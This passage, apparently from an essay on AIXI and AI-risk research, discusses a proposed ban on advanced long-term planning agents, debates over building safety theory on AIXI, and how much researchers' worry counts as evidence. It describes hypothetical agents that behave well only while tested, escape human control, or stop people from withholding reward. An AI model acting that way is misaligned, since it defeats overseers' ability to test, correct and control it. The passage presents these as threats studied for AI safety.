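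These documents show that Yudkowsky's sentence poorly described Hutter's published position in 2012, though they cannot show what Hutter said in private. In his later keynote, Hutter moved closer to Yudkowsky on reward control but still presented the pursuit of power as a conjecture.

### A proposal to ban advanced long-term planners

Cohen presented his argument to policymakers in "Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents", published in *Science* in April 2024. He wrote it with the legal scholar Noam Kolt, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics. They proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", systems designed to choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. Governments would also strictly control the resources needed to build one. Weaker planners,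 and systems that do not plan far ahead, would remain legal.

The reason for a ban, rather than required safety tests, is that testing such an agent would be either uninformative or dangerous. An agent that recognized a test could behave well until the test ended. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control would reveal more, but it might then escape.

The five coauthors used reinforcement learning as their main example because an agent that expects people to withhold reward has an incentive to stop them. But they extended the argument to long-term planners in general, so the proposal does not depend on whether trained systems pursue reward.

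It would be hard to decide which systems the ban covers. AIXI's equation specifies its horizon, but nobody can read a neural network's horizon from its parameters or safely infer it from the length of its training tasks. Controlling resources partly avoids this problem, because regulators can measure chips and computing power more easily than they can identify goals. Like Cohen's sealed room, the ban would also rule out much of what developers want to sell.

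The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 require developers of the most powerful models to address and report serious risks, but neither prohibits long-term planners as a class. Bengio and Russell later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute promoted in 2025. It calls for a broader prohibition until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public supports building it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and other researchers proposed an alternative to agents, a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

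### Whether safety research should build on AIXI

Bensinger argued in 2014 that AIXI is the wrong foundation for a theory of safe AI because it places the agent outside the world. A researcher who starts from AIXI may fix one problem after another, such as the dropped anvil, without correcting the assumption that causes them. Bensinger and others at MIRI wanted a theory of "naturalized induction", in which an agent treats its own reasoning as a physical process from the start.

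Wyeth thinks critics gave up on AIXI too early. They usually accept that it is an excellent model of superintelligence in a restricted setting. If it fails outside that setting, he argues, researchers should find out exactly where and why, since the details may reveal what makes alignment difficult. He compares this with computational complexity theory, where researchers often turn an obstacle into a theorem about which methods cannot work.

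He also doubts that embeddedness requires starting over completely. Besides Hutter's point about souls, he mentions that standard language model training does nothing special to teach models that they are part of the world. If engineers can work around the problem there, a small change to AIXI might be enough too.

These examples show that an agent can function without a correct theory of itself, but not that it would be safe. To judge safety, a researcher also needs to know what a superintelligent agent would do after discovering how its own mind works. Wyeth originally presented his defense of AIXI as a set of rebuttals to nearly all criticisms of it, but later called that description a drastic overstatement. He now considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but not formal enough.

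Orseau's work also complicates the division between the two camps. He is an AIXI researcher, yet he placed his agent entirely inside the world. He answered complaints that the result was hard to use by saying, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world." Wyeth objects that once other agents can read an agent's code, designing that agent becomes engineering for particular circumstances, and a general theory of decisions is of little help.

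Wyeth also bases the case for AIXI on what safety researchers can expect to see and change inside an AI system. Singular learning theory, which studies how a network's fine structure develops during training, may be too detailed, since researchers do not know which structure they want. Research on assistance games, in which a machine learns a person's goals while helping, tends to take the person and the machine as given and can hide the problem of locating the person in the machine's model of the world. AIXI's theory has an intermediate level of detail, with a predictor that researchers need not fully understand and a reward they can specify.

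This is a good fit for a pretrained model that developers then train with reinforcement learning, provided the trained system pursues the reward. One commenter on Wyeth's post suggested a use for AIXI that doesn't require this assumption, which is to treat it as a baseline and measure when trained agents behave like it. The experiments on o3 and its graders are a step toward such a comparison, and they would be worth doing whether Bensinger or Wyeth is right about foundations.

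### Why the researchers' concern is weak evidence

Wyeth reports that universal AI researchers generally take the risk of human extinction seriously. He suggests that studying AIXI might make people worried, since it is hard to believe that an agent whose only goal is reward is friendly, or that people who are already worried might choose to study AIXI. He guesses that the second explanation is more likely, and warns that his own career gives him a reason to think well of the theory.

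Suppose 90% of the researchers in a field are worried. If only worried people joined, the figure would be about the same whether or not the danger was real, so it would provide almost no evidence of danger. If newcomers arrived with ordinary opinions and became worried as they learned the theory, their change of mind would be better evidence, though it could still reflect their teachers' opinions.

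The early history fits both explanations. Legg won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, so the field had early ties to people worried about AI. Hutter, however, said in his keynote that he began because he was dissatisfied that AI researchers talked about intelligence without defining it. He expressed more concern in his publications over the next two decades, which selection into the field cannot explain. Progress in AI, the availability of safety funding or conversations with worried colleagues might explain this change as well as his theorems do.

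The researchers' opinions are also not independent. Hutter supervised Legg and Leike and wrote papers with Orseau, Cohen and Wyeth. If five experts separately concluded that the danger was real, and each was twice as likely to conclude this if it was real as if it wasn't, their agreement would multiply the odds of danger by 32. If they all relied on the same argument, it would multiply the odds by only about two.
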